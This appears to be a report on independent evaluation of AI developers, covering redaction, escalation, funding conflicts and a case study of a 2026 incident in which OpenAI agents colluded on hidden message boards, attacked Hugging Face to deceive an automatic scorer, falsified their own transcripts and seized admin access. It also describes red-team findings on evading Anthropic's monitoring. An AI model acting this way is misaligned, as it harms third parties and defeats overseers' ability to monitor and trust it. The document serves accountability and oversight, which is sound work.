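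METR also disclosed objections that it dropped or softened after private discussions. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the information it had about the scan a significant issue. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic provided more detail, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. Readers can see that METR changed its mind and broadly why, but they can't see all the evidence that persuaded it.

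Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks during ordinary work. In another private exchange, it later told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. If METR had just deleted its concern about the reported result, readers would not have learned of its new doubt about the other experiments.

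### Recording dissent within the evaluation team

Members of an evaluation team may also disagree with each other. METR's "uncertain" could mean that everyone on the team was unsure, or that half were convinced and half were not. The difference matters to readers because more evidence might resolve shared uncertainty, while a split may come from a dispute about how to interpret evidence that everyone already has.

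The team can reveal disagreement among its members by having each one write down a conclusion, and how confident they are in it, before they discuss it. Otherwise the less senior members may adopt the leader's view. The report can then give the majority's conclusion and the range of individual answers. Suppose three members think a model could probably evade the company's monitoring and two think it probably couldn't. Reporting that the team was divided three to two is more informative than a compromise none of them would have written, such as "the model might be able to evade monitoring".

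A member with a substantial objection should be able to add a short signed statement. Richard Feynman did this on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The commission printed his personal observations as an appendix to its report. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The commission still reached shared conclusions.

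If an evaluator publishes disagreement among its members, the developer will probably quote whichever member was least worried, and if it learns who that was, it may ask for the same person next time. The report should therefore state the majority view first and let members dissent anonymously. The developer should be able to remove words from a dissent only for reasons that would also justify removing them from the main text.

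### Separate reports and later corrections

Developers often summarise outside evaluations in the documents they publish with a new model. A summary can be accurate and still mislead, for instance by saying that an evaluator "found no critical issues" without mentioning the six serious ones it did find. This is why SecureBio publishes its own report, or sometimes a shorter statement, alongside the company's. Readers can then compare the two, so the evaluator doesn't need to accuse the company of anything. This works only if the evaluator can publish at about the same time as the company, since most people will read about a model in the week it comes out.

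Evaluators need the same freedom when they correct a report. If a contract requires the developer's approval for every publication, that requirement might also cover corrections, and the developer could approve those that help it and block the rest. It would be better if the right to publish a report included the right to correct it, and the developer checked corrections only for new confidential material. The developer should also have to tell the evaluator if it discovers that something it supplied was wrong.

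A correction should give the date, the old and new text, the reason for the change and its effect on the conclusions. It should also make clear whether the reason was a mistake, a change of opinion or a later event, such as a fix the company made after the report came out. METR (2026) included an appendix on the differences between its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, and promised an updated review if changes in the final public text materially affected its opinions.

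The evaluator can also restore removed passages once the reason for removing them no longer applies, such as after the company has fixed a security flaw or released a product. If each redaction has a review date, the evaluator doesn't have to reopen the negotiation to put the passage back.

### When the developer ignores or blocks a serious finding

Publication may be too slow if an evaluator finds that agents can switch off the program that monitors them. The company needs to know that day, and it will often act. Charnock and colleagues report that during the three weeks METR spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring, METR identified a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public account does not describe any formal process to follow if Anthropic had refused.

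Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first report serious findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This stops a warning from getting stuck in the team whose work it criticises and makes one person accountable for the response. However, that person works for the company, may want to play down a costly problem, and may lack the authority to delay a release.

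The evaluator could then go to the board or another oversight body. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board can overrule the managers only if it is independent of them and willing to. The evaluator also has to know that the managers have failed to act. If its engagement has ended, it may not find out until the next one, so the contract should require the company to report back on serious findings by a fixed date.

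Charnock and colleagues don't say exactly which findings should go to the board. A contract could send a finding there automatically if the named executive hasn't fixed the problem, or given a written reason for leaving it, by the agreed date. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's view of severity, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a complaint is worth damaging the relationship, and the executive can't reasonably treat it as a personal attack.

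In exceptional cases, such as a likely violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could send a mostly unredacted report to a government body. The contract would name the body and specify what should still be redacted. Unlike an evaluator, a government may be able to investigate and compel a company to fix a problem. But companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them, and Charnock and colleagues accept that this route will be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary. They recommend starting with reports to the executive and the board, and adding the government as the practice develops.

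These steps matter most when the developer can block publication. Charnock and colleagues describe an optional exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the evaluation's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also leave the public with no way of learning about a danger. An evaluator that accepts one should therefore insist on being able to reach the board and a government body.

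All of these routes are for the evaluation organisation to use, whereas whistleblowing is done by an individual, possibly against their own employer's wishes. An evaluation organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill may decide not to pursue a finding that one of its staff considers urgent. Charnock and colleagues therefore want individual evaluators to be able to report reasonably held concerns to the authorities without retaliation from either the developer or the evaluation organisation. Confidentiality terms would need an explicit exception for such reports, since evaluators may assume that an ordinary non-disclosure agreement forbids them to speak to anyone.

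### Legal protection and developers' worries

An evaluator who tries to break a system's safeguards without the company's agreement could be sued or lose their account. A safe harbour is a promise by the company not to punish this work if the evaluator does it in good faith and within agreed limits. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues announced an open letter, signed by hundreds of researchers, that asked AI companies for legal protection (not suing researchers) and technical protection (not suspending the accounts they use for testing). Speakers at a workshop in October 2024 repeated the request, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

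The original proposal was meant for independent researchers, many of whom have no contract with the company. Evaluators with a contract can write the protection into it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the protection cover testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed process. There is a precedent in computer security, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit to not suing over it.

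In autumn 2026 evaluators were still asking for such protection. Charnock and colleagues' September paper proposes adding the safe harbour to agreements, and in the open letter they published the same month, evaluators ask for protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that it did not specify how the reviews should work.

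A contractual safe harbour also has limits that better wording can't remove. It binds only the developer, so it wouldn't stop a lawsuit from a company whose servers a model broke into during a test. It also doesn't oblige the developer to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Losing the next contract is probably the retaliation they fear most, and it is hard to prove because the developer can always say it preferred another evaluator.

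Developers may hesitate too, because they worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion in October 2026 was to have employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. This might prevent some leaks, but employees are unlikely to speak openly to an evaluator while a colleague watches. Company laptops, activity logs and a ban on taking notes off the premises would protect most secrets with less effect on interviews.

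Developers also worry about lawsuits. Once a company shares an incident report or board minutes with an outsider, a court may be more likely to order the company to hand them over. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered a company to produce an investigator's report on a data breach. They suggest the evaluator should tell the developer about any such demand where the law allows, and the parties should ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They acknowledge that protecting whistleblowers could also increase a developer's liability, and that it is hard to define which information the protection should cover.

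A company that receives a written warning and does nothing can no longer claim not to have known about the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to ask for findings by phone, or not to ask at all. The evaluator should insist on putting serious findings in writing, because without a record neither the board nor a regulator could later establish who knew and when.

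## One investigation from first agreement to publication: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises for AI agents. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and admitted it publicly the next day. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

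On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes the attack. It also describes which data OpenAI gave the investigators, when the data arrived and what the investigators had to leave out, so outsiders can follow this engagement more closely than most.

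### From METR's proposal to seven questions

The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did and would have been willing to do, and then how their training had led to that behaviour. Investigators would need access to the models, transcripts and staff, and would also need to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how those parts influenced the behaviour.

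The agreement with OpenAI covered most of the first topic and none of the second:

| Question | In the agreement? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what instructions did they have? | Yes |
| What did the agents do, and what was their reasoning? | Yes |
| Did they conceal their actions or work together? | Yes |
| Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour? | Yes, at OpenAI's request |
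| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
| Was the incident part of a broader pattern? | No |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | No |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards work, and will its remedies? | No |

A narrow scope can have causes other than undue influence. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a smaller one could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI's other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were also checking what the models had done in its own and other people's networks. But those advisers were helping OpenAI with its own account, so their work could not replace an outside report on the safeguards.

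The question OpenAI added was a good one. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of them. Forlini reports that OpenAI's analysis also linked the worst behaviour to potentially impossible tasks. But the question is about a test that other people wrote, and the agreement excluded how OpenAI had trained the models. Readers therefore learn how the test encouraged agents to cheat, but not why these models responded to an impossible task by attacking another company.

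OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' transcripts and Hugging Face's own account both support the 13 July date, but checking the 26 June date was out of scope. Almost all the data the investigators reviewed was from 7 July or later, so in practice they studied one week.

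These dates suit a study of the attack on Hugging Face but leave out much of what the agents did to OpenAI. OpenAI staff had told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that the agents gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster between 13 and 19 July, and that OpenAI has said very little about what happened next. For anyone worried about losing control of AI systems, that week may matter more than the one the investigators studied.

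They also couldn't run the internal model that had led the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody could test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation, which was one of the things METR had wanted to find out.

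### Three visits and six drafts

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. When they arrived on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' main message board. They asked for additional material, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, though the entries arrived late on the final day.

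The investigators began writing on the premises, and on 1 August OpenAI sent the unfinished draft to their own accounts. They finished it that day and wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they had barely had time to use the larger datasets and didn't know how complete those datasets were. OpenAI sent comments on 2 August. The investigators returned a heavily revised draft that evening, and OpenAI invited them back to address their questions about the data.

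On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed list of what they would need to be more certain that they had seen everything relevant. They offered to continue without this material, as long as they could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to assemble the full data. On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators therefore worked mostly from transcripts they already had. They interviewed more staff, worked out roughly when each action had happened, and started matching messages to the agents that wrote them.

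This matching showed how much was missing, and in the draft they submitted on 7 August, the investigators warned that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI replied on 12 August with comments, redactions and the results of its own, larger version of their check, which supported their conclusion. It had also collected a more complete set of transcripts, and it invited the investigators to return. They revised the draft and, on 13 August, sent a new list of the data they needed. OpenAI said the next day that it could provide most of it.

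| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | The investigators' main doubt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | How had OpenAI chosen them? |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Why did they contain so little of the activity? |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | How much did small gaps and AI errors matter? |

The investigators submitted another expanded draft on 19 August. OpenAI sent comments and redactions on 20 August, received a new version on 21 August, and sent its last redactions and edits on 24 August. In total the investigators submitted six drafts and OpenAI responded four times, all within 26 days of the first submission.

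The investigators do not report ever refusing to publish. They told OpenAI what they would have to write if the data stayed as it was, and OpenAI eventually supplied better data. It is hard to know how much the warning contributed. OpenAI was still running its own investigation and may have found more transcripts by mid-August. But it also had a good reason to supply the missing data, because a report stating that most of the evidence was missing would not have helped OpenAI's credibility.

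The extra data changed the investigators' findings as well as their caveats. On the earlier visits, they had thought that PHASEONE, a recurring term on the message board, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the fuller data they learned that it was part of an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had given many of the others their assignments. They also discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the second visit, they could have warned readers to expect mistakes because data was missing, but they could not have told them about the misread name or the falsified transcripts.

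### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

OpenAI had recorded the message board separately from the transcripts, so the investigators could use it to check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and judged that 15 of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched the roughly 285 transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 messages and found only three. If the transcripts had been complete, they should have found nearly all of them.

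Three out of 15 is 20%, but the sample is small. The transcripts could have covered anywhere from about 4% to 48% of the attack messages (95% confidence interval).

The investigators' estimate was affected by missed matches as well as by chance. OpenAI searched the same transcripts for the same 15 messages in more detail and found six, or 40% (interval 16% to 68%), so the investigators must have overlooked three. This is easy to do when many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens. A bigger sample doesn't fix this kind of error. If a search misses half of the matches, the estimate will be half the true coverage whatever the sample size.

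OpenAI also took a larger sample. It drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to an agent in the transcripts. This narrowed the confidence interval to about 20% to 30%. The search had probably missed some matches too, and Wijk and colleagues put the overall coverage at roughly 30%. If that is right, neither of the earlier counts was surprising, because a sample of 15 would contain three or fewer matches about 30% of the time and six or more about 28% of the time.

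OpenAI's cooperation was especially useful here. The company could have stopped after pointing out that the investigators had found only half of the matches, but it also checked 300 messages. That check confirmed that the investigators' complaint was correct and that the transcripts OpenAI had chosen left out most of the attack.

OpenAI had selected those first transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule that the investigators could understand and assess. It searched the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the address of the main message board and handed over the 1,196 that matched, bringing the total to about 1,300.

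The investigators then repeated their check with 100 random messages from that week. They traced 93 to the specific action in which an agent wrote them. They traced six more to an agent in the dataset but couldn't find the action, in most cases because part of the agent's record was missing. They couldn't trace the last one at all. The new sample included messages on every subject, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier three out of 15. But with only one message in 100 untraced, the transcripts can't be missing many of the agents that were organising the attack on the board.

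The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The sample supports this as a best estimate, although the lower end of the 95% interval is just under 95%. They estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because most transcripts were missing small pieces.

The investigators attribute the gaps in the logs partly to resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and removed recent activity from its transcript. Some transcripts also appear to end early, and the investigators don't know how many or why. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs, which assumes more than the evidence shows.

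The check could reveal missing agents only if they had posted on the main board. The investigators knew that agents had also communicated elsewhere, and judged from the transcripts that this was a small minority of the relevant communication. But an agent that never used the main board would probably not have been in those transcripts.

### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's help

The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and write summaries, which came to well over a thousand pages. OpenAI made this possible by turning off filters that had been interfering with the analysis. It also raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Neither change gave OpenAI a say over their conclusions.

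But it left them dependent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described an agent's malicious and deceptive action without making clear that the action was either. When the investigators had another copy review the same action, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the action. The investigators didn't catch the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

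A model from another company could have reread a random sample of the transcripts, though OpenAI might reasonably have refused to send its raw data to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem. It might have been worse at the task, but it would have made different mistakes.

The transcripts also didn't record when each action took place, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times quickly enough. So the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the current time. They then picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. Their estimates were mostly accurate to within seconds or a few minutes. This check worked well because the investigators chose the actions, so OpenAI couldn't select easy ones, and looking up 20 times was a small enough job for it to do.

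The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for other facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw nothing to suggest otherwise. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems for it themselves. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

### What OpenAI could change in the report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general terms. Beyond that, it could redact anything that wasn't already public. Nearly all of the evidence came from its private records, so it could have removed almost any of it. Its known interventions fall into three groups:

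| What OpenAI did | Type | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found three more of the 15 messages | Correction | The report gives both counts |
| Removed details of how the internal model was trained and used | Confidentiality | A note marks the gap, but not how much it matters |
| Allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning | Confidentiality | Brackets mark the paraphrases, but the originals are secret |
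| Removed the reasons behind an estimate of lost activity | Confidentiality | The estimate is public, but nobody can check it |
| Set the dates and added a question | Influence | Readers know about both and can allow for them |
| Prompted edits to structure, emphasis and tone | Influence | Neither the number of edits nor their direction is known |

The limit on excerpts is the hardest redaction to assess. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators chose which to keep and paraphrased some of the others. A numerical limit makes some sense if OpenAI was worried about how much raw reasoning rivals could study, but less if particular passages contained secrets, because OpenAI should then have selected passages for removal based on their content.

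Paraphrases are a poor substitute for quotations in a study of what agents intended, because much depends on the exact words. The agents' reasoning is also often cryptic. The investigators left out one passage because they were so unsure what it meant that a paraphrase would have looked more precise than their understanding was. If they had been free to quote it, readers could have tried to interpret it themselves.

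A redaction weakened the case for a less important figure, the estimate of lost activity. The investigators first calculated that resets had wiped out 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. They thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI had the investigators' reasons removed as intellectual property, so readers have to take the lower figure on trust, although the result of the message check is consistent with it.

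The public record doesn't contain enough information to judge the edits to structure, emphasis and tone. OpenAI may have asked the investigators to move a confusing section, or it may have persuaded them to make an alarming finding sound routine. The investigators also made corrections in response to OpenAI's comments, but they don't list them, so nobody outside can apply the test for a factual correction. A published note of the material changes would have helped readers judge both the edits and the corrections.

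The investigators also held back without OpenAI asking them to. They write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. Their concern was partly for the public, because a developer that regrets an investigation may keep the next incident to itself. But that restraint doesn't help readers judge how serious this incident was.

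Some evidence suggests that they remained free to speak outside the report. According to Platformer, within days of publication Cotra, one of the report's authors, wrote on her own Substack that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". OpenAI's comments may have affected the report's tone, but they didn't stop her from publishing such an alarming interpretation.

The investigators' redaction summary at the top of the report excludes removals that they note elsewhere, so a reader who wants to know what is missing still has to go through the text and footnotes.

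OpenAI also saw every draft from the investigators, and it acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their assessment informed its own analysis. But the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it and their assessment came out on 26 August, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI benefited from correcting its account before publication, and the public would also have benefited if the investigators had been able to say where they disagreed with it.

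### The critics and the precedent

According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), the New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation, allowing data on only one week and limiting other access. OpenAI did limit the data to one week. "Dictated" is a fair description of how the dates and redactions were set, but it is less fair for the questions, since six of the seven resembled ones METR had already proposed.

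In the letter, Blumenthal asks OpenAI whether it denied the investigators anything they requested. Part of the answer is in the investigators' timeline, which shows that OpenAI didn't supply the fuller data they described on 3 August until the third visit, and that even then the set of transcripts was narrower than they had proposed.

Blumenthal also reports that, after the report came out, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. The investigators had estimated only how much communication about one attack took place away from the main board, so the posts don't contradict that estimate. But the posts are strong evidence that the investigation's scope left out a lot. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and the posts suggest that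 it was.

Other critics object that OpenAI could set any terms at all. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. In the US, manufacturers help investigate air crashes because they know the aircraft best, but a government agency decides what to examine and writes the report. No such agency exists for AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

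A limited investigation can also take the place of a fuller one. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI for logs of several incidents, the company referred him to the METR and Redwood report, among other documents, according to a letter from his office. He called the response insufficient. The investigators had studied one week of one incident and could publish only 30 excerpts, so their report could not have met his request. In September Senator Hawley opened his own inquiry, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outside investigation as incomplete and limited in scope.

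The investigators acknowledge these limits but still call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice when they doubted the data. No law required any of this. The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. This corrected the public account, which held that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their exercises, when they already knew how to produce them.

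The investigators' access set a good precedent, particularly OpenAI's response when they showed that its data was incomplete. But another developer could now cite the terms to justify choosing the dates, excluding its own safeguards and redacting anything that isn't public, and still call the result independent. An evaluator negotiating after the next incident should ask for the same access and for the narrower redaction rights that METR had already obtained for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

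The next investigation may also be technically harder. The investigators could reconstruct what the agents were thinking because the models reasoned in ordinary language and OpenAI had kept the text. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released eight days after the report, is harder to monitor. Senator Blumenthal's office cites warnings, including a post by Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, that technical changes in Astra could make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat this kind of investigation. If a model no longer writes out its reasoning in a form people can read, investigators won't have the evidence they had in August, even if the developer hands over every transcript.

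## Staying independent over repeated work with the same developer

When the investigators of the Hugging Face attack made some of their decisions, they considered whether developers would invite outsiders in again. OpenAI hadn't asked them to, and a better contract wouldn't have prevented it, because they were thinking about future investigations. An evaluator that works with the same few companies year after year has this worry every time. It may also want a company's money or computing power, and its staff may have friends there or hope to work there.

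### How judgments can shift without an instruction

A report contains many close calls, such as whether to grade a weakness as significant or minor. Suppose each report has 20 of them, and an impartial evaluator would decide 10 in the developer's favour on average, while one that wants to be invited back would decide 12. Nobody could detect this bias from one report, since an impartial evaluator would reach 12 or more about 25% of the time by chance. Over ten reports, the total would be 120 out of 200, and an impartial evaluator would reach 120 or more only about 0.3% of the time.

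To notice whether close calls tend to go the developer's way, somebody has to record them from one report to the next. If they do, the developer may just have had the better argument more often. The evaluator can check by asking a colleague with no ties to the company to decide a sample of the same questions.

Payment can affect where an evaluator looks for mistakes in its own report. If one developer provides 40% of the evaluator's income, some of the evaluator's staff could lose their jobs over a harsh report. Its director might then spend the last week before publication rechecking every critical finding and none of the favourable ones. The report would become milder even though each correction was honest.

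Free computing credits have a weaker effect of the same kind. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement on METR's website that AI companies had given METR credits and non-public access to support its research. An evaluator that relies on such gifts may plan its research around them and drop projects that the company is unlikely to support.

Friendships mostly affect whom an evaluator believes. After two months of lunches with an engineer, an evaluator will probably ask her fewer questions about a gap in the logs than they would a stranger. But the engineer may tell a friend about a problem she wouldn't mention in a formal interview.

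An evaluator who hopes to join the developer in two years has a reason to build a reputation there for finding clever bugs and to avoid calling the safety team negligent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that some assessors come from AI companies and may still hold shares in them, which they usually can't sell for some time.

Finally, evaluators may end up judging their own advice. *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems* reports that METR's March 2026 exercise at Anthropic produced recordings of covert attacks and a small set of test problems, which METR expected to help Anthropic improve its monitoring. If Anthropic uses this material, METR will partly be reviewing its own work when it next reviews that monitoring.

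### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers its assessors direct payment, credits or both, and says payment never depends on the results. SecureBio follows the same rule. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and states in every public report which arrangement applied. A developer that pays regardless of the results can't buy a particular finding, but it can still reward a friendly evaluator by hiring it again.

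Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for evaluations led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it is paying Accenture itself because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

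Accenture's business ties to Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If a damning report made customers wary of Anthropic's models, another part of Accenture could lose work. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Faculty's evaluators may well be more scrupulous, but readers cannot easily check.

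METR relies on donors instead. In August 2026 it announced that they had committed around $71 million in six months. Its free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than 1% of that. METR could therefore afford to pay the normal price for released models and accept free access only to models that aren't for sale.

Donors can also have a financial interest in an evaluator's findings. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its links with people who invest in or work for Anthropic. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, according to The Straits Times. That statement doesn't cover investors or ordinary employees, who could also lose money if a report lowered a company's value. An evaluator can help readers judge its independence by naming its large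 donors and any stakes they hold in AI companies.

Donors might also push an evaluator towards alarming conclusions. A donor who gives because they fear a catastrophe may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding low risk. METR has repeatedly concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, which is some evidence that it has resisted this pressure.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies contribute to a common fund, for example 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company when they wrote. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. However, they want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, so developers would have a lot of influence while the rules were being written. A company could also stop contributing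 after a bad report unless it had committed to contributing for several years.

| Arrangement | What it solves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays a fee (OpenAI's offer, Anthropic and Accenture) | The evaluator can afford large projects | The developer decides who earns the next fee |
| The developer covers costs (SecureBio, sometimes) | The evaluator makes no profit from the work | Some salaries may still depend on it |
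| Donors pay, and the developer gives credits (METR) | Salaries don't depend on the developer | Donors' interests, and research planned around credits |
| A pooled fund chooses and pays | No single developer picks or pays the evaluator | Developers supply the money and control access |

None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access, so financial independence removes only one of its reasons to be agreeable.

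### The promises of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would help verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, though Nadella cautioned that a few entities shouldn't control the oversight.

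The AI Evaluator Forum, which had already published its AEF-1 standard, endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible, according to Charnock and colleagues. A public letter of 18 September seems to contain the same conditions. The letter says that evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". AI companies should not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on what they find.

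Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. The conditions may also miss some conflicts. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. But an assessor that a developer might buy has much the same conflict as someone the developer might hire, even though no company owns it yet.

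Charnock and colleagues identify seven things evaluators and developers need to settle: what the evaluators examine, how they get information, how long they stay, when they come, what legal and security terms apply, what they publish, and whom they warn about a serious problem. On each, the options range from little scrutiny to a lot. For instance, evaluators could visit only when the developer wants them to, or they could visit on a schedule, after an incident, or without notice.

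The paper recommends continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. At a minimum, evaluators would examine the monitoring and security controls for internal agents, and whether models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intend. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If continuous assessment isn't feasible yet, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits of flexible length for now.

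### Why closer access helps and why it is risky

Evaluators had already worked inside both companies several times in 2026:

| Exercise | Access | Length | Reporting terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring, published in March | One METR employee, part of the monitoring systems | Three weeks | Full report to Anthropic, redacted version to some METR staff, public summary |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, published in August | Three investigators, data supplied by OpenAI | Six days | Public report, from which OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
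| OpenAI's monitoring, published in October | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks | Public account by METR |
| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, published in November | Four METR researchers, internal data and interviews | 11 weeks | METR's main conclusions public, most of the best evidence removed |

In the March exercise, METR found that changing a single setting could make Anthropic's systems misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its systems for outsiders to test remotely, but the real systems change constantly, so the copy might soon be out of date. An evaluator on the premises can also compare what people say with what it sees, and ask about any difference the same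 day.

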